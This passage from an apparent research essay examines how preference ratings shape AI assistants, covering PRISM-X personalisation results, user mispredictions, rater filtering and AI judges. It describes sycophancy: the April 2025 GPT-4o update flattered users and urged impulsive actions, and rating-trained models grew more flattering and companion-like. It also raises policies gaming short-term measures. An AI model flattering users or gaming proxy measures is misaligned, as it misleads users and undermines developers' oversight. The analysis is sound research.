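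Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how much harm they do. Questions raised acceptance by 15 points for correct recommendations and 13 points for flawed ones. Suppose accepting a correct recommendation saves the user one round of revision, and accepting a flawed one does as much harm as k extra rounds. If 5% of recommendations are flawed, the extra acceptance does more good than harm if k is below about 22 (0.95 × 15 / (0.05 × 13)). In the experiment, two thirds were flawed, so the limit was about 0.6. An assistant that rarely makes mistakes can ask questions about dinner plans with little risk, but for a change to important software, k could be far above 22.

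Satisfaction scores measure none of this. They also can't reflect flaws that people miss, and some kinds are very hard to see. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error, even though they could check the sources.

### What people think drives their choices

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by asking people in general terms what kind of help they need. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about their choices with the choices they made. GPT-5 generated 16 scenarios about work emails, which varied in urgency, effort to reply, importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Fifty professionals each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and, for each pair, chose the one in which they would rather have an AI draft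 the reply. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

On average, participants ranked urgency first. But urgency had almost no correlation with which scenarios they chose, while effort had a correlation of 0.60. Participants mentioned urgency or time pressure in 20% of the reasons they gave when choosing and in 66% of their reflections afterwards. Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful deadlines are easy to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting help with hard thinking.

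They call the result a complete inversion, which overstates it. Participants ranked effort a close second, with an average rank of 2.18 compared with 2.06 for urgency. Relying on these rankings also made predictions only modestly worse. Weighting the factors as people had ranked them predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour. The behavioural weights therefore predicted 27 more of the 750 choices than the ranked weights did, and they may have had an advantage because they came from choices in the same study.

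The finding fits PRISM, where people's general priorities did not predict how strongly they rewarded length, but their comments on particular answers helped predict it a little. People seem better at saying what was wrong with an answer than at describing their preferences in the abstract. This is a reason to be careful with settings menus, especially ones that ask users when the assistant should step in.

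The study by Lai and colleagues is weaker support for judging help by its effects. Lai and colleagues recommend learning from which suggestions people accept and override, but those choices are still momentary preferences. Nobody in the study received a draft, so it can't show whether people chose the emails where a draft would have helped them most. A person who wants AI to write the hardest emails may be choosing the ones they would have learned the most from writing.

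### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user at the expense of good advice. Besides flattering people, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

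OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 below a candid one, and the ratings signal scores it 0.6 above. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the ratings signal, the candid answer leads by 0.2. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. If both answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the trained policy flatters the user 12% of the time with the first weights and 73% with equal weights.

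The checks before release had the same weakness as the new signal. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural concerns block a launch even when user tests look good.

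The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, and researchers have also found sycophancy after ordinary preference training. But OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs data contributed on its own. User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem within days of the release.

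In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help when people come to regret the advice they got. It would do less for the students in Turkey if they had never taken the exam, because people who always have the help they depend on may stay satisfied with it for years.

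### What developers' principles say about users' interests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish behaviour guidelines that tell their models to consider more than the literal request. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organised the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent, the foundation, means helping people pursue what matters to them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

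These values can conflict for the student with the failing test, whose instruction favours the complete repair even though a hint would better support their ability to act alone. OpenAI treats its new guidance on agency as a set of defaults, which suggests that someone who clearly wants only the answer should get it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new examples for giving little guidance on hard cases, because several considerations all support the same answer. Requests like the student's are among those where guidance would be most useful.

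Anthropic addresses this kind of request more directly in its constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. The January 2026 version tells Claude to consider a user's immediate request, the goals behind it, their right to make their own decisions and their long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it, but the case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. The constitution also says that when Claude fixes one bug, it should point out others it notices, but not necessarily fix them.

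Both companies start from the user's own purposes and use longer-term interests to interpret the request, rather than simply telling their models to produce the best measured outcome. Anthropic's test of reflection is still based on preferences, but on those the person would hold after thinking about the consequences, and evidence about effects can inform that thinking. A student who learns that freely given answers lowered exam grades by 17% might ask for hints instead. A student who knows the figure and still wants the answer has made a different kind of choice from one who wants the answer without knowing it.

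### Adults who want an answer and no lesson

Many adults use an assistant so that they don't have to learn something. A person who asks for help with a tax form once a year may never want to understand the form, and would lose time on a lesson. In the formula for the student, v is low for this person, so the immediate answer is better whether help is judged by its effects or by ratings. The trials mostly measured learning because their participants were students, so they provide little evidence about how to help people with other goals.

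Effects are also much slower and more expensive to measure than preferences. A rater can compare two explanations in a minute or two. But suppose a developer wants to know whether a new style of explanation raises the share of users who can fix the next test on their own from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about 1,600 users in each of two groups, and all of them have to attempt a later task without the assistant. If the style might help novices and hinder experts, the developer needs that many people at each level of expertise.

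Even a large body of research can give false confidence. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had reported a benefit. Walker and colleagues found some gains that lasted from three days to a week, but no evidence yet on whether AI produces lasting ones. A developer who can't wait years for long-term results will have to train on short-term measures that may predict them, and the policy can learn to exploit those measures just as it exploits ratings. An assistant rewarded when students solve the next problem alone could raise its score by steering them towards easy problems.

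It is also unclear what entitles a provider to refuse an adult's clear request for that adult's own good. The provider usually knows little about the person's goals and may have commercial reasons to prefer one outcome. Its evidence could also be wrong for that person, as the contrast between the Turkish students and Cao and colleagues' college students shows. For most requests, the assistant can instead give the answer and mention once that it could explain the steps or offer a hint next time. It should not keep asking, since participants in Oh and colleagues' study lost trust in agents that did.

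An assistant is most clearly justified in withholding an answer when the user asked it to in advance. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), which draws on more than 75 studies, compares the learner to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Learners can likewise restrain themselves in advance so that they aren't tempted to take the easy answer. An assistant could offer a study mode that gives only hints until the user has made a serious attempt. If the user demands the answer halfway through, the assistant must choose between two instructions from the same person. A mode that is too easy to switch off will fail the people who need it most, but if adults can't switch it off, the provider has taken the decision from them. A short delay before the mode switches off might be a reasonable compromise.

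### Children

The justification is different for children. Adults already make many decisions about a child's education, and a school doesn't let a 14-year-old skip practice because the student would rather have the answers. Children also have less experience of the consequences of their choices, and failing to learn a skill can limit their choices later. A teacher already has the authority to set an assistant to give students only hints, but a company would need to establish its authority to impose the same rule on adults.

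How much a user knows affects which help will work. A 40-year-old engineer who is new to a programming language may learn as much from hints as a teenager would, but the engineer, as an adult, can still decide not to learn the language.

Age may also affect which help works, though not in a simple way. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the effects can differ with a child's age and the skill the child is developing. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study with tentative evidence that a little math practice with AI might help struggling middle school students, and another in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and grades.

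The case for overriding momentary preferences is therefore strongest for children, but there is less evidence about what should replace those preferences for children than for other users. Most of the student trials that Walker and colleagues added in November took place in colleges and universities, and only five in US schools. In one of those five, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for middle school students. Students improved significantly on the material they had practised, but only when the software made them answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. Students rating the software after each problem might well have given it lower ratings because of that rule. However, the researchers found no significant overall improvement on a later test.

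## Does fitting the person beat a good shared model?

In the running example, fitting answers to casual users and experts gave an average value of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the best shared default, but those values were only illustrative. To measure the actual gap, researchers have to build both assistants and let the same people compare them without knowing which is which. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM-X with the people whose ratings had trained the fitted assistant.

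### Four assistants compared blind

In September 2025, about 22 months after their original ratings, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned to compare four models. The generic model was a small Llama model as Meta released it. The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO training on all the PRISM ratings. The personal model was the same Llama after P-DPO training, which adds a learned code for each participant. The prompted model had no extra training, but its system prompt described the participant with either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations.

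Participants discussed PRISM's three kinds of topic and a new one, their emotional wellbeing. For each topic they typed one opening message, saw four replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, ranked and rated the models, and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

| Model | First choice | Rating | Felt personalised | Weekly price |
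|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +7.0 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +5.5 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −3.9 | −$0.22 |

The last three columns give the difference from the generic model, with ratings on 100-point scales. Pooled training accounts for three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. Fitting the individual added 1.46 points over the pooled model (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8). One person's ratings typically varied by about 22 points between conversations, after allowing for the model and the topic. In the final rankings, the personal model ranked above the pooled one 51% of the time, which could be chance.

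The personal model's 1.46-point lead also depends on how the researchers handled technical faults. Some replies failed to appear, most often from the pooled model, and a failed first reply cut a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these failures, and without that adjustment the lead is 4.0 points. The lead is 0.9 points if the failed conversations are excluded, and 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, if every participant who encountered a fault is excluded.

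Participants were poor judges of whether a model was personalised to them. The pooled model felt more personalised than the generic one despite having no information about the individual, while the prompted model had their profile and felt less so. After the first reply, 79% of the time people's favourite was also the one they called most personalised, so they may largely have been reporting what they liked.

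The small average gap has several possible explanations. Most participants had given PRISM about half a dozen conversations, which may have been too few to reveal their tastes. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may also have fitted people indirectly, by learning what people who ask about particular topics tend to like. Finally, some people may have gained much more than the average. If one person in ten gained 14.6 points and nobody else gained anything, the average would still be 1.46.

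The experiment can't establish that the gain came from fitting the model to each person. P-DPO also trains the model differently from ordinary DPO, and no participant tried a model that used someone else's code. If someone else's code had worked equally well, the gain would have come from the training method.

### How much of the advantage is length

First replies averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the two trained models. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the favourite by 1.57, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their comparisons with length held equal. The table compares each trained model with the generic one, and an odds ratio of 1 means no advantage.

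| Measure | Pooled | Pooled, equal length | Personal | Personal, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, first choice | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Odds ratio, ranked first at the end | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating, in points | +4.33 | +2.54 | +5.78 | +3.26 |

For first choices, length accounts for nearly all of the pooled model's advantage and about two thirds of the personal model's (measured in log-odds). Length can't explain the gap between the two models, because their first replies were about equally long. In the final rankings, length accounts for roughly two thirds of both advantages, and the two models are level. In the ratings, length accounts for a little over 40% of each advantage, and adjusting for it halves the personal model's lead over the pooled model to 0.72 points.

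The first replies give the cleaner test, because later in a conversation people who like a model may talk to it more and so receive more text from it. Even for first replies, holding length equal also removes the benefit of any useful extra content. Kirk and colleagues take the personal model's remaining advantage as a sign that the codes captured preferences other than verbosity. That is plausible, but the odds ratio of 1.14 for first choices is barely distinguishable from 1.

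The prompted model did worse in first choices and final rankings, but this disadvantage disappeared at equal length. The result is therefore weak evidence against the profiles and custom instructions in commercial products, especially since the study used small open models and unoptimised prompts.

All these replies were as short as the PRISM answers used in training, so an assistant could hardly score better in the experiment by distinguishing users who want 100 words from users who want 300.

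### Flattery and companionship

Training on ratings changed more than length. Kirk and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, grade each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained models scored higher than the generic and prompted models by 0.50 on sycophancy, 0.46 on specificity, and 0.63 on relationship-seeking, which means acting as a companion, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences.

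With length and the other traits held equal, ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying the trained models' increase in length and each trait by the associated rating difference gives a rough breakdown of their appeal, with about 2.2 points from specificity, 1.9 from length, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. These associations can't prove what caused the higher ratings, but they suggest that part of the improvement came from flattery and friendliness.

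Pooled training on ratings can also teach these habits, so a shared default does not protect against them, though the personal model had the highest average score on all three traits. With both trained models, when either the user or the model sent a more flattering message, the other tended to reply with slightly more flattery.

Ratings taken after a few minutes can't show the longer-term effects of personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who sought advice from language models every day for five days. It compared a model that used earlier conversations, one that used survey answers, and one that had no personal information. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalisation. Without the third model, the researchers might have attributed those changes to personalisation.

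### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how useful and comfortable they would find six kinds of personalisation, and how much control each would leave them. Active methods, which use what people deliberately tell the assistant, averaged 74.2 out of 100. Passive methods, which use information people haven't given as instructions or ratings, averaged 52.5.

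| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76 |
| Ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, by camera | 36 |

The camera accounts for part of the gap. Without it, the passive methods would average about 58. The more practical comparison is between written instructions and chat history, which differ by 12 points. People rated chat history nearly as useful as instructions (6 points lower) but felt it gave them much less control (15 points lower).

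Some versions of the prompted model used participants' own written preferences, which were the most acceptable source, but none matched the personal model's average rating. Still, a provider that wants users to accept personalisation has good reason to ask them what they want before mining their conversations.

### Why other datasets show larger gains

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The paper compares eight ways of predicting individual preferences on three datasets that differ greatly in how much users disagree. It reports differences of up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagree.

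| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Match between majority and individual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated, with opposite tastes by design | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models standing in for people | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The last column gives the range across users of how often the majority's choice matched their own. Dong and colleagues use two limits to define how much personalisation could help:

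room for personalisation = best accuracy the user's own consistency allows − accuracy of the pooled model

Simulated users in P-SOUPS never contradict themselves, so a model fitted to each user could in principle predict every choice. A pooled model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 51 to 59% of the time, more than 40 points lower. People are less predictable. If the TL;DR raters picked the summary they favoured nine times in ten, no model could predict more than 90% of their choices, only 3 to 9 points better than always predicting the majority's choice.

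Consistent with this pattern, personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, where the dataset's creators had built in opposite tastes for expertise, informativeness and style. On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with human ratings, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. This agrees with PRISM-X. Fitting the person can help a great deal when people want opposite things and the data show it clearly, but neither condition seems to have held strongly for the real people in these studies.

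Average accuracy is a weaker guide for users with unusual tastes. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A reward model trained only on that user's choices succeeded where the pooled reward model failed. The reward-model version of P-DPO had the best average accuracy on all three datasets but served this user only partly. Choosing the method with the best average would therefore give a worse result to the user who most needed personalisation.

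Dong and colleagues also tested how much data a new user must provide. A method that learns from existing users how to adapt to new ones came close to the best achievable accuracy on Personal-LLM with 30 to 300 choices from the new user. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on pooling. Real people would probably need to supply more choices, because the users in this test were perfectly consistent.

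Fitting also weakened skills the reward model already had. After the researchers trained it further on individual users' choices, its RewardBench scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. Scores fell substantially with the two simulated datasets but stayed largely stable with TL;DR. RewardBench measures how well a reward model recognises better answers, so the drop doesn't mean that users received 20% more harmful ones. But an assistant trained with the weakened reward model could learn to give worse answers.

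### Expertise and time pressure

Developers could also adapt the assistant to what users know instead of what they have liked. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* tested this with an assistant for a company's data-management software. Novices got fuller explanations, examples and step-by-step directions, while experts got short, technical answers. Participants worked on two sets of eight exam questions, one with the adapted assistant and one with the ordinary version, and had ten minutes for each set.

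Three of the 16 recruits, all experts, never used the assistant, which left 13 people to analyse. Their average score on questions where they consulted it rose from 58.1% to 62.0%. Novices and experts improved, but the average for the four people with intermediate knowledge fell from 56.3% to 51.3%. The result is suggestive at best, because even if all 13 had consulted the assistant on every question, the gain would be only about four more correct answers in total.

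Participants rated the adapted answers slightly more helpful but harder to understand, and reported more mental effort and frustration. The researchers suspect that novices couldn't absorb long answers within the time limit, and the adapted assistant was also slower. When four novices later compared answers to some of their own questions without a time limit, they found the adapted answers more helpful in 79% of comparisons and easier to understand in 86%. The same novice may therefore want a full explanation when they have time and a short answer when they don't, and an assistant that adapts only to expertise would not account for this.

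The study also found that writing style can be a misleading sign of expertise. In the company's earlier records, experts had written longer questions and used more jargon than intermediate users. During the exam, novices wrote the longest questions with the most jargon, because they often copied the exam's wording. An assistant that relied on these cues would have mistaken novices for experts and given them the shortest answers. A shared default that adapts to the wording of requests could make the same mistake.

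### What simulated users get wrong

Much of the evidence for personalisation comes from simulated users, including the tests of profiles with invented cat and dog lovers and the training of agents that ask questions. Kirk and colleagues checked how well simulation works by having GPT-4o play each returning participant, using that person's demographic details, values and stated preferences. In one version, the simulator read the participant's conversations and ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

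Both versions recovered the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. But the version that read the real conversations put the pooled model ahead of the personal one, reversing the comparison that matters most here. The simulators were also poor at predicting individuals. They correctly predicted the participant's favourite 40% of the time when reading the real conversations and 32% when holding their own conversations, against 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

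A simulator can reproduce the overall results without using any information about individuals. Kirk and colleagues estimated from the final rankings that the personal model had a 31% chance of coming first, the pooled model 30%, the generic model 22% and the prompted model 17%. A simulator that drew favourites at random in those proportions would reproduce the overall result but match individuals' favourites only about 26% of the time (0.31² + 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.17²). One that always picked the personal model would be right about 31% of the time, nearly as often as the simulator that held its own conversations.

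Simulated users also behaved differently from real people. The ones that held their own conversations ranked the first model on their list best 45% of the time and the last one only 7%, while real people showed little bias towards either position. These simulated users wrote polished messages, agreed with the assistant far more than people did, and avoided subjects such as abortion. They preferred longer answers about as strongly as people did. A developer could therefore use them to detect a general drift towards verbosity, but shouldn't rely on them to find out which users want brevity.

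Better user simulators may help. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. An assistant trained with a model that was only told to play a user beat the untrained assistant in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%.

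Tests against the training simulator would have hidden this failure. With the role-playing partner it trained with, the first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, almost as high as the second assistant's score with that partner. With the simulator based on real messages, the first assistant scored 72.9 and the second scored 82.5. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no clear improvement, but enlarging the simulator based on real messages did.

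On a separate benchmark of real requests, the second assistant outperformed the first most in creative writing, role-play and editing. There was no clear difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the assistant deals with the user. Realism seems to matter most for open-ended requests where people's tastes are likely to differ. But Suh and colleagues trained assistants for users in general. Training for personalisation would need simulators that behave like particular people, which is harder.

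### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give the personal model much more data, perhaps 60 or more conversations per person, spread over several months so that lasting tastes can be told apart from passing ones. Answers would range from a sentence to several hundred words. Some participants would unknowingly use another person's code, to test whether fitting the model to the individual helps.

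The pooled model should be as strong as developers can make it. It should respond to cues in the request, follow instructions about length, and include a correction for the general bias towards longer answers. Otherwise the personal model might do better only because it fixes faults that better pooled training would also fix. The researchers should report results for people with unusual tastes separately and repeat the comparison after weeks of use.

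With PRISM-X's design, the experiment would need about 900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.46 points, and about 3,700 to detect the 0.72-point difference that remained at equal length. If the benefit is larger with longer histories and more varied answers, fewer people would be enough. If it isn't, the average benefit may be too small to justify collecting so much personal data, though some individuals could still gain a lot.

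Researchers should test initiative separately, because all four models in PRISM-X only wrote replies. Programmers could use a coding agent on their own projects for several weeks, alternating between a well-trained shared policy and one fitted to their past approvals and corrections. Researchers would count unwanted changes and needless questions, measure the time spent undoing work, and ask which agent people preferred. They should also include a version in which users choose their own approval settings, since the fitted agent is worth building only if it does better than those settings.

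## Whose preferences win when children, experts and casual users share a model

If personalizing a good shared model improves it only a little, most people will keep using an assistant shaped by other people's judgments. Developers decide whom to hire as raters, whose feedback to collect, which disagreements to discard, and who or what evaluates the finished assistant. Each of these decisions can reduce a group of users' influence.

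Suppose children join the casual users and experts in the running example, and the assistant can also give guided hints. The table's values for children include what they learn, so a child who would rather have the answer may still be better off with hints.

| | Share of users | Long answer | Brief answer | Guided hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 51% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Experts | 34% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
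| Children | 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average over all users | | 0.404 | 0.591 | 0.322 |

The brief answer still has the highest average when children are counted. Hints would become the best single default only if children made up more than 39% of users.

Pooled training does even less for the children, because it ranks answers by how often they win comparisons. If the raters have exactly the same mix of preferences as the users and always choose consistently, and children split evenly between the long and brief answers, the long answer beats the brief one with 58.5% of the votes, and both beat hints with 85%. With β = 0.1 and all three equally likely before training, the trained policy gives the long answer about 94% of the time and a hint less than once in 100 million responses. Children could therefore almost never see a hint, even with their full share of the votes.

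Giving hints to the children and brief answers to everyone else raises the average to 0.696. Fitting all three groups perfectly would raise it to 0.747. Knowing only which users are children is therefore enough to get about two thirds of the possible gain over the best single default.

### Who rates and who uses

Far fewer people rate answers than use them. Zhang and colleagues report that 189 people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, labelled an average of 225 examples each for MultiPref. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, who labelled an average of 75 each. Both collections required fluent English, and HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States. PRISM recruited more widely, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that over 65% of its participants were white and over 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

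The choice of requests narrows the data further. More than 95% of the requests in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users volunteered their conversations. The team removed non-English requests. It also removed requests containing snippets of popular programming languages, because the raters lacked coding expertise. That was sensible, but it means HelpSteer2 contains little evidence of how programmers want an assistant to help with code.

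The later *HelpSteer3* collection (2025) partly fills this gap, with feedback on work in 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages other than English. It also shows how a rater's job can affect their judgment. Some annotators wrote feedback on answers and others edited the answers in response. When the two groups disagreed, the researchers more often sided with the feedback. They suggest that editors had a reason to overlook large problems, which took more work to fix. Paid raters also don't have to use the answers they judge, so their tastes may differ from those of users with the same background.

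None of these collections reports any raters under 18, although many children use assistants. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. About a quarter used some form of AI every day. Among the AI users, 85% had used it for schoolwork, and 21% did so daily. The survey did not measure what share of all users are children, so the 15% in the example is only an illustration.

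The best evidence that preferences differ by age comes from adults. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each person held the same conversation with two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

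Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But group sizes were similar across all three measures, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered most. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in the value of representative raters. Their youngest group starts at 18, so although a 12-year-old's preferences probably differ from a 30-year-old's, this study can't show how.

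Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match census data, a standard remedy for unbalanced samples. If experts are 40% of users but only 20% of raters, for example, a developer can give each expert's rating a weight of 2 and each casual user's rating a weight of 0.75. Weighting can't help a group with no raters, because there are no ratings to weight.

### Feedback from people who are already using it

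Feedback from live use includes people the developer didn't hire as raters, but it gives the most influence to those who use the product often and choose to respond. In the three-group example, casual users outnumber experts by 1.5 to 1. If each expert gives more than 1.5 times as many ratings as each casual user, the brief answer overtakes the long one in the pooled vote and becomes the default, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

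This could correct for having too few experts among hired raters. It could also overcorrect, since frequent users may have settings and habits that newcomers lack. Children would still lose, because both adult groups prefer either answer to a hint. Many children might vote against hints too, so more feedback from them could make hints even rarer.

Users can also opt out of contributing data. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a setting that controls whether a person's data helps improve the company's models. A user who turns it off gains privacy but loses some influence over those models. If experts are more likely to find the setting and turn it off, or parents turn it off for their children, the remaining data will represent experts or children less well.

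### What the filters remove

Developers then discard some of the ratings. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used much the same filter as for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. When the first three raters' helpfulness scores for an answer were more than two points apart, the researchers added two more raters and kept the three closest ratings. The company that supplied the raters also removed work by people who often disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped the samples whose ratings were still too far apart, about 10% of the total. Altogether they excluded roughly half of all ratings.

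This procedure can remove almost all of a minority's influence on the labels. Suppose 15% of raters score hints high, the other 85% score them low, and the gap is more than two points. The kept ratings will favour hints only if at least three of the five raters belong to the minority, which happens 2.7% of the time. If 60% of raters are casual users and 40% are experts, the experts' preference decides 32% of the labels. Removing raters who often disagree would reduce the smaller group's influence further.

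HelpSteer2's original public release left out the most divided samples. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 24% diverging pairs comes from the full set of about 12,000 pairs, not the 10,681 first published. A developer who used only the original release would have underestimated how often people disagree.

The filtering raised agreement on helpfulness from a κ of 0.47 in the first ratings to 0.79 in the final data, and a reward model trained on the result led a standard benchmark in June 2024. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding, and a high benchmark score can't show whether the model still serves people whose ratings the filter removed.

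The average effect of length can also hide disagreement. In HelpSteer2, verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, down from 0.26 in an earlier dataset. Wang and colleagues welcome this as a sign that a reward model won't learn to favour padding. But the correlation would also be close to zero if half the raters liked detail and the other half disliked it just as much. Even after filtering, raters agreed less about how verbose an answer was (κ = 0.55) than about how helpful it was.

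A better filter would distinguish a mistake from real disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four ratings, because a single dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. It cites earlier work to note that random mistakes by two people on the same item may be 100 times less likely than a mistake by one. A developer could distrust a single dissenter but keep a two-to-two split as evidence that people want different things.

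### AI judges and public leaderboards

After training an assistant, developers often use another language model to compare its answers with a competing assistant's. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a judge detects when people disagree. They gave it pairs of answers with known human ratings and a standard prompt that allowed ties. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

| How people rated the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
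|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Sharply divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often for pairs people disagreed about as for pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for divided pairs overall, but not for the sharply divided ones. When the judge names a winner on a divided pair, it treats one group's taste as quality. A judge that reflected human opinion would have declared far more ties in both collections.

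These judgments also discouraged assistants from asking for clarification. On deliberately vague requests, a judge gave responses that asked an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for answers that covered several readings. Length may explain part of the gap, because answers covering several readings are probably longer and AI judges have tended to favour longer answers. In a small check on requests from a public benchmark, the response that asked a question lost in five of six cases. Judges might also mark down guided hints, since they too withhold a complete answer, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test hints.

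These judges are from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But a stronger judge won't necessarily return more ties, since it may just favor the same kinds of response more consistently. Developers can easily repeat the test on any new judge by checking whether it returns more ties as human disagreement rises.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive requests from benchmarks that use AI judges. This is reasonable for measuring general ability, but developers who rely only on the remaining requests won't learn how the assistant behaves when users want different things. They could keep the divisive requests in a separate test and report the results for each group of users.

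Public leaderboards use human votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors type a request and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Petrova and colleagues criticise it because the voters select themselves, are anonymous and often decide after a very short exchange. A model can top the ranking by pleasing frequent visitors, and nobody can tell how many of them are experts or children.

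Chatbot Arena introduced a style correction in 2024 that adjusts for formatting as well as length. Like the length correction for reward models, it makes padding less effective but doesn't show how tastes differ. If 60% of voters prefer long answers and 40% prefer brief ones, a long-winded model and a terse one of equal quality rank equally after the correction, so an expert reading the ranking still can't tell which to choose. Separate rankings for different groups, like those for age, would be more useful.

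### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of maximising the average, a developer can try to help whichever group the assistant serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this idea into a training objective:

maximise (the lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

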